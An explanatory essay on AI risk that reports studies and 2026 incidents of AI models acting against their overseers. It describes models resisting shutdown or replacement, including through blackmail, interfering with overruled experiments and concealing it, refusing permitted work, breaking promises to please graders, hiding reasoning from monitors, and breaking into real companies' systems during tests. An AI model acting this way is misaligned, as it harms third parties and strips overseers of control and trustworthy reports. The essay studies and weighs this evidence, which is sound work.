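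Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, objects mainly to the fifth step. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that companies should stop rushing to build AI that acts on its own. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals, and that could also check whether another system's proposed action was too dangerous. It is unclear whether such a system could stay free of goals, or whether anyone would choose it over an agent that carries out tasks. Bengio co-founded Element AI, which ServiceNow later bought. In 2025 he started a non-profit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI, and its early supporters include the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn.

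Nate Soares holds the bleakest view of the four. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that developers grow AI systems and do not really design them, so nobody chooses what the systems end up pursuing. They expect that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would pursue something for which humans are of no use, and they want governments to agree to stop its development. Their confidence goes well beyond what the shutdown sum or the power-seeking theorems support, because neither establishes how often training goes wrong. Soares worked at Google before he joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is funded by donations, including Tallinn's. The institute would lose its purpose if the danger turned out to be small, but it has asked for a ban on the product AI companies most want to build.

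## What experiments and real incidents show

Theory can't establish how often training produces a system that resists correction, so researchers have tried to measure it. They put AI models in situations where misbehaviour would help with a task and count how often the models misbehave. In July 2026, AI companies began disclosing that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, which gave researchers real events to study too.

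### The blackmail study

Anthropic ran the best-known experiment, which it described in May 2025. Its new model, Claude Opus 4, worked as an assistant at a fictional company, where emails revealed that an engineer planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In most runs Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. Fortune (2025) points out that the scenario left the model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail.

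The next month Anthropic published a larger study of what it called agentic misalignment, which included other companies' models. According to a June report in Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic itself called "extremely contrived", the models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. The Decoder reports that the researchers had tailored the scenarios to Anthropic's own models, so the differences between companies mean little. But the high rates for other companies' models suggest that the behaviour was not unique to Claude.

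The researchers tested whether the models were only following orders, since replacement would frustrate the business goal they had been given. They removed the goal and assured the models that the new model would have the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. In their reasoning, some wrote that nobody could verify the assurance, and others wrote that self-preservation was critical. The researchers couldn't tell how much this behavior was due to anything like a wish to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up.

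*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, gave more varied results. One simulation was set in an AI company where managers had overruled an AI agent's objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. Only one of the other 11 models concealed any interference, and it did so once. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, changed or blocked the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team.

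A model that concealed nothing in only 20 runs could still have a true concealment rate of up to about 16%, by the method Lynch and colleagues use for their margins of error. They also deliberately looked for failures and refined the scenario against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against using the results to rank models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test.

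### Shutdown and clearer instructions

The most direct test of the off-switch argument comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. If a model still managed to answer later problems, the researchers counted that as resistance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

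The researchers had not initially told the models whether the maths or the shutdown mattered more. When they told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% after they explained that this applied even if the shutdown interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when they wrote that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

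Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, rebuilt the experiment, providing an independent check. The team ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter standard than Palisade's.

| Instructions to the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow the shutdown | 84% |
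| Shutdown comes before the maths, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down only after finishing the maths | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. The warning about replacement is the most informative of these, because a model with a survival instinct should have resisted most strongly there. Gemini's written reasoning suggests a more mundane explanation, because when it failed to comply despite being told to allow the shutdown, it usually raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

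Palisade's researchers agree that the models were probably trying to finish the task, not to stay alive. The two teams differ more over how reassuring this is. The DeepMind team regards the result as evidence that unclear instructions could cause accidents, not that models have agendas of their own. If one plain sentence removes the behaviour, developers can add it, but they can only write instructions for the conflicts they foresee, and the DeepMind team does not claim that its wording would work elsewhere. The off-switch argument also applies to any model with an unfinished task, whether or not it has a survival instinct, which explains why the models complied once they had finished.

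Thorstad thinks the Palisade study gives little support to fears of catastrophe, because it covered only one task, a maths quiz in which nobody could come to harm, and clearer instructions largely stopped the models from resisting shutdown. He also argues that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance, but this is fair only for the runs with clearer instructions. Before that, o3 and GPT-5 had resisted about as often as Grok 4. He is right that a maths quiz can't show what a model would do if shutting it down were the only way to prevent a disaster.

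### How much depends on the prompt

Google DeepMind researchers reported in March 2026 that the earlier blackmail and self-preservation results came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the goal (described in Kahn 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Without such language, the risk of sabotage fell to almost nothing, and the researchers noted that businesses almost never include it in their prompts.

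Jannes Elstner reports a similar result from four realistic settings in which an agent could gain resources or protect itself by scheming, the researchers' word for covertly pursuing a misaligned goal. The rate was near zero for every model except Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed in 3% of runs in one setting. Prompts the researchers wrote to provoke scheming could raise the rate a lot, but text from commercial agents' prompts rarely did. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (2026), Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues placed opportunities for misconduct in Google's research code. They found no unprompted scheming by Gemini, though it sometimes schemed when the prompt gave it a hidden goal or encouraged it to act independently.

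A team from the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses got a much more alarming result without any language about the goal's importance. Kahn reports that the researchers gave seven models routine work at a fictional AI company that, if done properly, would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. All seven took steps to protect the other model at significant rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of runs when it had a record of working well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly and called the shutdown unethical.

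Dawn Song, who led the research, says her team doesn't know why the models did this. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data and safety training that taught the models too broad an idea of harm. The fictional company was called OpenBrain, like the leading company in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 story by Daniel Kokotajlo and others about an AI takeover. A model trained on discussions of that story might have continued it.

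The 99.7% figure is therefore hard to interpret, but the study includes a more useful comparison. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs when another model was present and in 1% when none was. A general survival instinct would not explain that difference, which shows how sharply a model's behaviour can change with a detail its developers may never have tested.

Google has an interest in reassuring findings about Gemini, just as critics say Anthropic has an interest in alarming findings about Claude. The university team had less reason to favour either kind of result, and some of its worst results came from Gemini. But its scenarios were less realistic than Google's, so the disagreement is not evidence that anyone was dishonest.

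### Pleasing the grader

All these studies test models by placing them in invented situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the safety lab Apollo Research and at OpenAI, examines a problem that develops during training. It tests whether a model does what its developers intend or what it expects its automatic grader to reward. Nobody can tell when the two coincide, so the researchers made them conflict.

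Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and do a programming task that was hard to finish without it.

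| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Another way to compare these figures is by odds, the number of broken promises for each one kept. For the early version, changing what the grader wanted roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise:

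(0.40 ÷ 0.60) ÷ (0.24 ÷ 0.76) ≈ 2.1

For the late version it multiplied them by about 68:

(0.87 ÷ 0.13) ÷ (0.09 ÷ 0.91) ≈ 68

The same pattern appeared in a second test, about falsifying reports. Højmark and colleagues also measured harmless habits, such as whether a model used single or double quotation marks in its code. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more than earlier ones did, on average over 14 sets of tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, and results were mixed on the other two.

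This comparison is better evidence than a dramatic transcript because the two copies did the same task after the same amount of extra training, and only the content of the documents differed. The result supports the worry that training can teach a system to pursue its score, and it is bad publicity for a company that sells programming agents.

The result has limits. OpenAI gives its public models safety training, which these versions never had, and most of the tests involved programming. The researchers also checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, which is plausible but leaves some doubt about how precise the method is.

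### What the apes taught the critics

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, is the most thorough criticism of research on scheming. It compares that research with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and many scientists thought they were close to a breakthrough. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs made by his own chimpanzee, Nim. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs asking for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

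Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers also rely too much on striking anecdotes. In a well-known example from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 supposedly tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, and nobody has published the full prompts.

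Critics also complain of missing comparisons. One study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though the model may just have played badly. In other studies, the cover story largely determines how alarming the behavior looks. If a researcher tells a model to recommend one dessert and then mentions that another is better, nobody will see a threat to humanity when the model wavers between them. If the model wavers between a task and an order to shut down, the same behavior is treated as evidence that it resists shutdown. In the blackmail study, the scenario closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

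Finally, Summerfield and colleagues object to words such as "pretending", which imply human motives. They compare a model, which can play many roles, to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly without being one. They add that much of the research comes from a small, close-knit community that expects very powerful AI soon, so its members may be inclined to see what they fear. They want better evidence because they think the risk may be serious, and they don't say that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

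Evan Hubinger worked on four of the studies they criticise, including the blackmail study. In his reply he accepted much of the criticism and agreed that a claim about how often models misbehave needs good comparisons. But he argued that some experiments have a different purpose. If a developer's training is supposed to make a model always behave well, one failure, even in a peculiar situation, shows that it doesn't. He also objected to the suggestion that Anthropic had admitted the artificiality of the blackmail scenario only in supplementary material, because the company had discussed it prominently.

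Hubinger's answer defends the claim that such behaviour is possible, but it doesn't justify treating 96% as a forecast of what Claude would do in an office, as a reader of the headlines might. He replied to the comparison with an actor by saying that people who use a model mostly meet the same character, the default assistant, and that this character's conduct matters whatever lies behind it. The comparison is also weak because an AI agent that slips into the role of a villain, unlike an actor with a stage gun, may have access to a real email account.

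Critics also suspect that the models are repeating science fiction, and Anthropic came to a similar conclusion about the blackmail. The company believes the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic says its newer models no longer do it. If this is right, stories about machines like Skynet may have helped produce the behaviour that people then cited as evidence that such machines are a real danger. The experiment would then be much weaker evidence for the instrumental argument, in which the system works out for itself that shutdown is a problem, though the behaviour could still be harmful.

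### Break-ins during tests

One of these objections does not apply to the incidents of 2026, because the targets were real. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and that OpenAI later found the models had used an internal message board to help each other without the company's knowledge.

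Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), that three Claude models had broken into three organisations. In each test, the model had to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular had left the connection open.

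In the first case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one in four runs, took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real, but it continued. Anthropic later added that it had deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident by uploading malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The malicious software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Mythos 5 then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's systems. Early in the run it had written that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it later argued that the internet it had reached was a simulation.

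An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

The delays are worrying. Anthropic told the three organisations on 27 July, four days after it began its review, but the earliest of those break-ins happened in April. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the break-ins. The public did not learn of the January incident until September.

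On 5 August Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had also broken into another company. Meta did not name the company, and said Irregular had left the internet connection open by mistake, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), quoted in Willison (2026). Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, describes Meta's statement as brief and vague, though Meta promised Fortune a full account after its investigation. In September Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Willison notes that Irregular had run that test too.

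The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty connection can't explain this case.

### From a misconfiguration to recklessness

In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents more to faulty test arrangements than to misalignment, since Claude had accepted the prompt's statements about the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

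Anthropic's researchers reran the incidents from various points with altered evidence. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the earlier part of the run were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing and that its actions were reckless.

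Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked far less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped its attack, which looked encouraging in July, but it continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by luck.

These reruns meet Summerfield and colleagues' demand for comparisons better than most of the earlier experiments do. They also address the group's complaint about attributing human motives to models, because "reckless" here means that the model keeps going when evidence of harm increases, which can be measured without knowing whether Claude has beliefs.

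People who think the danger is mainly poor security still have a good case. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, treats both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as containment failures that familiar security practices could have prevented. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise blames a mistake in the test environment rather than a model's decision to break out. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. But the open connection explains only how Claude reached the internet, not why Opus 4.7 continued to attack a company it had identified as real.

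Those who fear loss of control can point out that nobody chose these targets, and that the companies had no warning from their tests before release. But the incidents were rare. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43. This estimate is rough because a faulty connection affected only some of the tests, but even a low failure rate may be too high for systems that people use on a huge scale.

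Some observers saw even these disclosures as publicity. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks in its subtitle whether the disclosure was a real worry or marketing. Chirag Mehta, an analyst at the firm, joked that Anthropic was boasting of three break-ins to OpenAI's one. Anthropic gained attention, and its September assessment uses the incidents to argue for slower AI development. But in July it had chosen the less frightening explanation, which is odd if it wanted to advertise a dangerous model. The marketing theory fits Meta and Google even less well, since Meta said very little and Google confirmed its break-ins months after they happened.

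### Whether anyone lost control

None of these incidents was a loss of control in the full sense, because there is no sign that people tried to regain control and failed. In the four break-ins involving Claude, Anthropic found no sign that the model had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to conceal its actions. In some cases it had tried to stop the task. This is strong evidence against the idea that Claude was hostile and waiting for a chance to act, although most of it comes from Anthropic's own investigation. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed with the company to conduct another investigation, with access to staff and further records.

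There is also some evidence that developers can reduce the problem. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%, a rate that would still be alarming in ordinary use. The newer models did harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test can't establish what they would do on the real internet.

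Anthropic also reports that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three main break-ins, and that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. A different monitor, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The company was running these tests without the usual safeguards, and nobody was watching closely enough to intervene. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic discovered the break-ins only when it reviewed its records months later. The incidents therefore can't show whether Claude would have resisted being stopped, because nobody tried to stop it.

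## What a speaker's motive says about the risk

Most of what the public knows about these experiments and break-ins comes from AI companies, and so does nearly everything it knows about their unreleased models. Someone who suspects the companies of marketing has to decide how much of this to believe, and what to think about the danger if they believe none of it.

### A claim and its source

Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that her chimney is about to fall, and he would earn money by repairing it. His financial interest has no effect on the chimney's condition. If she concludes from it that the chimney must be safe, she commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a claim is true by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it.

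She would still be right to consider what he stands to gain if she can't get up to the roof. Her only evidence is then his word about the chimney, and how much it should count depends on whether he would have said the same about a sound one. Once she has climbed up and seen the mortar crumbling, his motive no longer matters.

People who warn about AI sometimes give reasons that others can check and sometimes give only their word. Anyone can redo the arithmetic of the off switch, and HAWK's designers could examine the attack on their scheme. But when an employee says an unreleased model is frightening, the public can't examine the model. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, argues that "conflicts alone aren't discrediting" and that people should judge arguments and evidence on their merits. This is good advice about the off switch, but it helps less with the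 unreleased model, because the public has only the employee's word to judge.

### How much a warning is worth

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a speaker's claim should change a listener's mind. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a woman starts with a 10% belief that AI poses a serious danger. She can picture 1,000 worlds that look the same to her, and in 100 of them the danger is real. An AI company would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real. If it weren't, the company would still warn with probability 0.6, because warnings bring publicity. So she would hear a warning in 90 of the dangerous worlds and 540 of the safe ones. When she does hear one, her belief should rise to:

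90 ÷ (90 + 540) ≈ 14%

A critic then persuades her that the company would warn with probability 0.9 whether or not the danger was real. She would now hear the warning in 810 of the safe worlds:

90 ÷ (90 + 810) = 10%

She should drop the four points she added because of the warning and return to 10%, since the critic has shown that the warning is worthless as evidence. He has given her no reason to go lower. For that, he would need evidence about AI itself.

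A company's warning is evidence against a danger only if companies are more likely to warn when the danger is imaginary. A cynic might argue that they are, because a company with a dangerous product would hide the fact, as cigarette makers did. If a company had a 30% chance of warning about a real danger and a 60% chance of warning about an imaginary one, someone who had thought the danger 10% likely should lower that to about 5%. The cynic's argument goes further than the marketing charge usually does, and it fits badly with the summer of 2026, when companies announced break-ins that had really happened.

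An employee who gives up money to resign in protest provides better evidence. Suppose a well-placed employee would do this with probability 0.10 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it weren't:

10 ÷ (10 + 45) ≈ 18%

The resignation is unlikely either way, but twice as likely if the danger is real, compared with only one and a half times as likely for the company's warning. It is a costly signal, an act that is informative because someone who did not believe in the danger would be unwilling to make the sacrifice.

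This calculation is easy to misuse, however, because the public hears about the people who resign and not about those who stay. In a company with thousands of employees, somebody will probably leave in alarm even if the alarm is unjustified. The number who leave, how much they know and how many colleagues agree with them are therefore better evidence than a single resignation.

### What departing staff gave up

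Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before any of their stock vests, or becomes theirs to keep. Coxon left before then and forfeited all of his. Nobody has published what those shares would have been worth. Mills points out that other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested. Leaving cost them less money than it cost Coxon, but they had also seen much more of the companies they left.

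A second former employee, Zarkesh (2026), criticised Anthropic in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published a week after the company's flotation. Zarkesh describes joining in October 2024, rising to lead an internal research infrastructure team and leaving about three months before the letter appeared. The letter doesn't mention shares, but some would probably have vested under the six-month rule. If so, Zarkesh had a stake in the company they were criticising, which would make the letter more credible as testimony, though the letter probably had little effect on the share price.

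Companies can also show they are sincere by giving something up. Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying its next big pretraining run, and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. This praise is more credible than a press release because Zarkesh had left the company and doubts that its effect on the world has been good.

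Anthropic once promised to halt development if it could not control the risks, but later withdrew the promise, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Such a promise is easy for a company to keep until it has to stop development. Anthropic lost much of the credit it had earned for the promise by withdrawing it, even if it had good reasons.

### Fears inside the companies

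On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The article relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. They told her that the models were "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests". Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

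OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". In Mills's account, neither company disputed that the fears exist.

A story about secret models too powerful to release appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, which could suggest marketing. But a company planning publicity would hardly have its staff accuse its executives of being out of touch with the dangers. Anonymous sources also gain no fame from speaking. Some of them worked for neither company, though, and readers can't tell which company each of the others works for, what any of them saw firsthand or how many were repeating the same office conversation. The cryptographic findings of December have since supported the claim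 that the models are powerful, but nobody outside has confirmed that they are hard to contain.

One reason for anonymity had been in the news since the beginning of October, when Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers and that some of the material they allegedly shared might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its public account on 9 October, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

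The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

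Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a rule about confidential material for the sake of safety. Outsiders who haven't seen the material can't tell whether that happened here. The three didn't choose to lose their jobs, so the loss is weaker evidence of their beliefs than Coxon's resignation is of his. In their letter, they also say they fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, the silence of their former colleagues is poor evidence that those colleagues are content.

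### Many voices, one circle

Suppose three employees resign at their own expense, and each resignation is again twice as likely if the danger is real. Newspapers would report three resignations whether or not the employees decided independently, but the effect on a reader's belief should differ. A reader who starts with a 10% belief in the danger has odds of 1 to 9. If the three decided independently, each resignation doubles the odds, which end at 8 to 9, or about 47%. If the second and third resigned only because they trusted the first, the odds double once, to 2 to 9, or about 18%.

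The actual warnings lie somewhere between these extremes. Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him, which makes it much less likely that he was an eccentric or had misunderstood his employer. Their agreement adds less to the evidence that AI is dangerous, because they had worked in the same offices, read the same research and had access to many of the same models.

Anthropic's connections extend well beyond its current staff. Paul Christiano has ties to the company, and Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade Research, left Anthropic in 2022. A critic who distrusts Ladish can ignore Palisade's shutdown experiment and rely on Google DeepMind's version instead.

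Zarkesh, who used to work at Anthropic, describes its staff as intelligent and well-meaning people who share many of the same biases, which makes the biases hard to notice. Zarkesh questioned the company's effect on the world while working there, but only saw the extent of their own motivated reasoning after leaving. Motivated reasoning means finding arguments for what one would like to be true, and people who do it are usually sincere.

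So even perfect evidence that the speakers are sincere would not prove that the danger is real. Coxon writes of senior people at AI companies, "I hear the same people express fear privately", and Lovely quotes an employee of one company who had also talked to its rivals' founders and usually found "quite a genuine concern". Both reports are second-hand, but they count against the theory that the executives are bluffing. They are little help in judging whether the executives are right. If frightened people would resign just as often in a safe world as in a dangerous one, a resignation could prove that someone was frightened and still give the woman in the example no reason to move from 10%.

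Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) acknowledges that the company's founding belief in AI's importance may sound grandiose, because almost everyone who has said such things about their own work has been wrong, "often laughably so". Presumably most of those people were sincere, so sincerity doesn't show that a claim is true. The essay argues that there is still enough evidence to prepare seriously. This is the right kind of answer because it directs readers to the evidence rather than the founders' conviction.

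### Who gains from alarm, and who from calm

Executives who play down the danger have interests too. In late 2024 Lovely compiled what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. He reasoned that they should have been spreading such talk if it served the industry, but Elon Musk was the only current leader of a Big Tech firm to say outright that AI threatened humanity's existence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought it "overhyped", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft wasn't worried. But Nadella's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

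Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about AI, which he compared to a microwave oven. In the two years after ChatGPT appeared, Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. Nvidia sells chips for training AI and would presumably sell fewer if governments limited training. By the same reasoning, if Huang would call AI harmless whether or not it was, his saying so shouldn't lower anyone's estimate of the danger. Investors such as Andreessen and Sacks, who want light regulation for the companies they fund, are in a similar position.

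Lovely's survey is good evidence against the claim that fear of extinction profits the technology industry as a whole. It doesn't rule out the narrower claim that this fear helps companies such as Anthropic, which have little to sell except AI. Microsoft and Amazon had large established businesses to protect from regulators and less need for dramatic publicity. Zuckerberg seems to have seen Facebook's position the same way. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, he met Musk in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

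Google offers a better test, because people with the same shareholders disagree in public. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, noted in a company-by-company record from late 2025 that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, regularly talks about extreme risks. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at a 2025 summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Commercial interest can't easily explain this difference, unless Google benefits from having both messages. Pichai has also given a warning of his own, telling CBS in 2023 that the downside of AI was that humanity might lose control of it.

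Sam Altman's record fits the cynics' view best. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he asked the Senate for federal licensing. The Future of Life Institute records that by 2025 he was telling lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. A reader of Lovely's article commented that Altman's conduct fits someone who used fear to win support for OpenAI and dropped it once safety cost money. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, though he guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015. Altman has since moved back towards caution and, according to Mills, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. His statements alone can't show whether he is following the evidence or the market.

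Silence can also be uninformative. The Future of Life Institute found that the leaders of the Chinese developer DeepSeek did not discuss extreme risks, but Beijing had reportedly told the company not to talk to the media without approval.

Groups that campaign about the danger have money and audiences at stake as well. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required its video makers to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. ControlAI, a British campaign group, had barely 8,000 views across its own channel but 1.6 million for a single video it paid someone else to make. YouTuber Drew Spartz's video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and it then reached 10 million views. The experiment was the same under either title, so the extra views are evidence only of what people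 click on.

In their survey of scepticism, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy deny that safety research could be a significant scheme to collect money. They argue that if AI turned out to be easy to make safe and all the safety researchers lost their jobs, humanity would be better off than if nobody had ever studied the question. That may be true, but it doesn't show that researchers whose jobs depend on a danger judge it fairly. The survey also sets out to reveal sceptics' motivations "implicitly" and sorts their arguments by the kind of mistaken thinking behind them. Explaining why opponents are wrong before showing that they are wrong is close to the genetic fallacy, and many critics of AI companies do the same with the companies' warnings.

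Those critics also have something to sell. Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* would have found fewer readers if it had argued that AI was only partly a con, and a writer whose newsletter has mocked AI for years would be embarrassed, and might lose subscribers, after a change of mind. Soares and Yudkowsky have the same interest in the opposite conclusion. Royalties don't make any of these books false. A reader who ignored everyone with something to gain would ignore almost everyone on both sides.

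### Why people who fear AI build it

Amodei publicly agreed with Coxon, which led paddo to conclude that "the disagreement was never about the facts". Amodei and Coxon disagreed about what to do, and many people find Amodei's choice baffling. If someone believes that a technology might kill everybody, the obvious response is to avoid building it.

In his resignation thread, Coxon writes that many people at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed what is at stake for civilisation. He writes that people at Anthropic have, but that they believe nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first.

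Amodei gives the company's answer in his September essay. He argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others will compete with it on safety. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, as Amodei holds, a careful builder can reduce it.

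This answer depends on how other companies react when a careful one joins the race. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 15% if only less careful companies build advanced AI and 10% if a careful one leads. Joining then lowers the risk by five percentage points. But if the extra competitor makes all the others hurry, and the hurry adds six points, the chance rises to 16% and the careful company has made things worse. Its employees could sincerely believe they were making everyone safer because they hadn't noticed their effect on the other companies.

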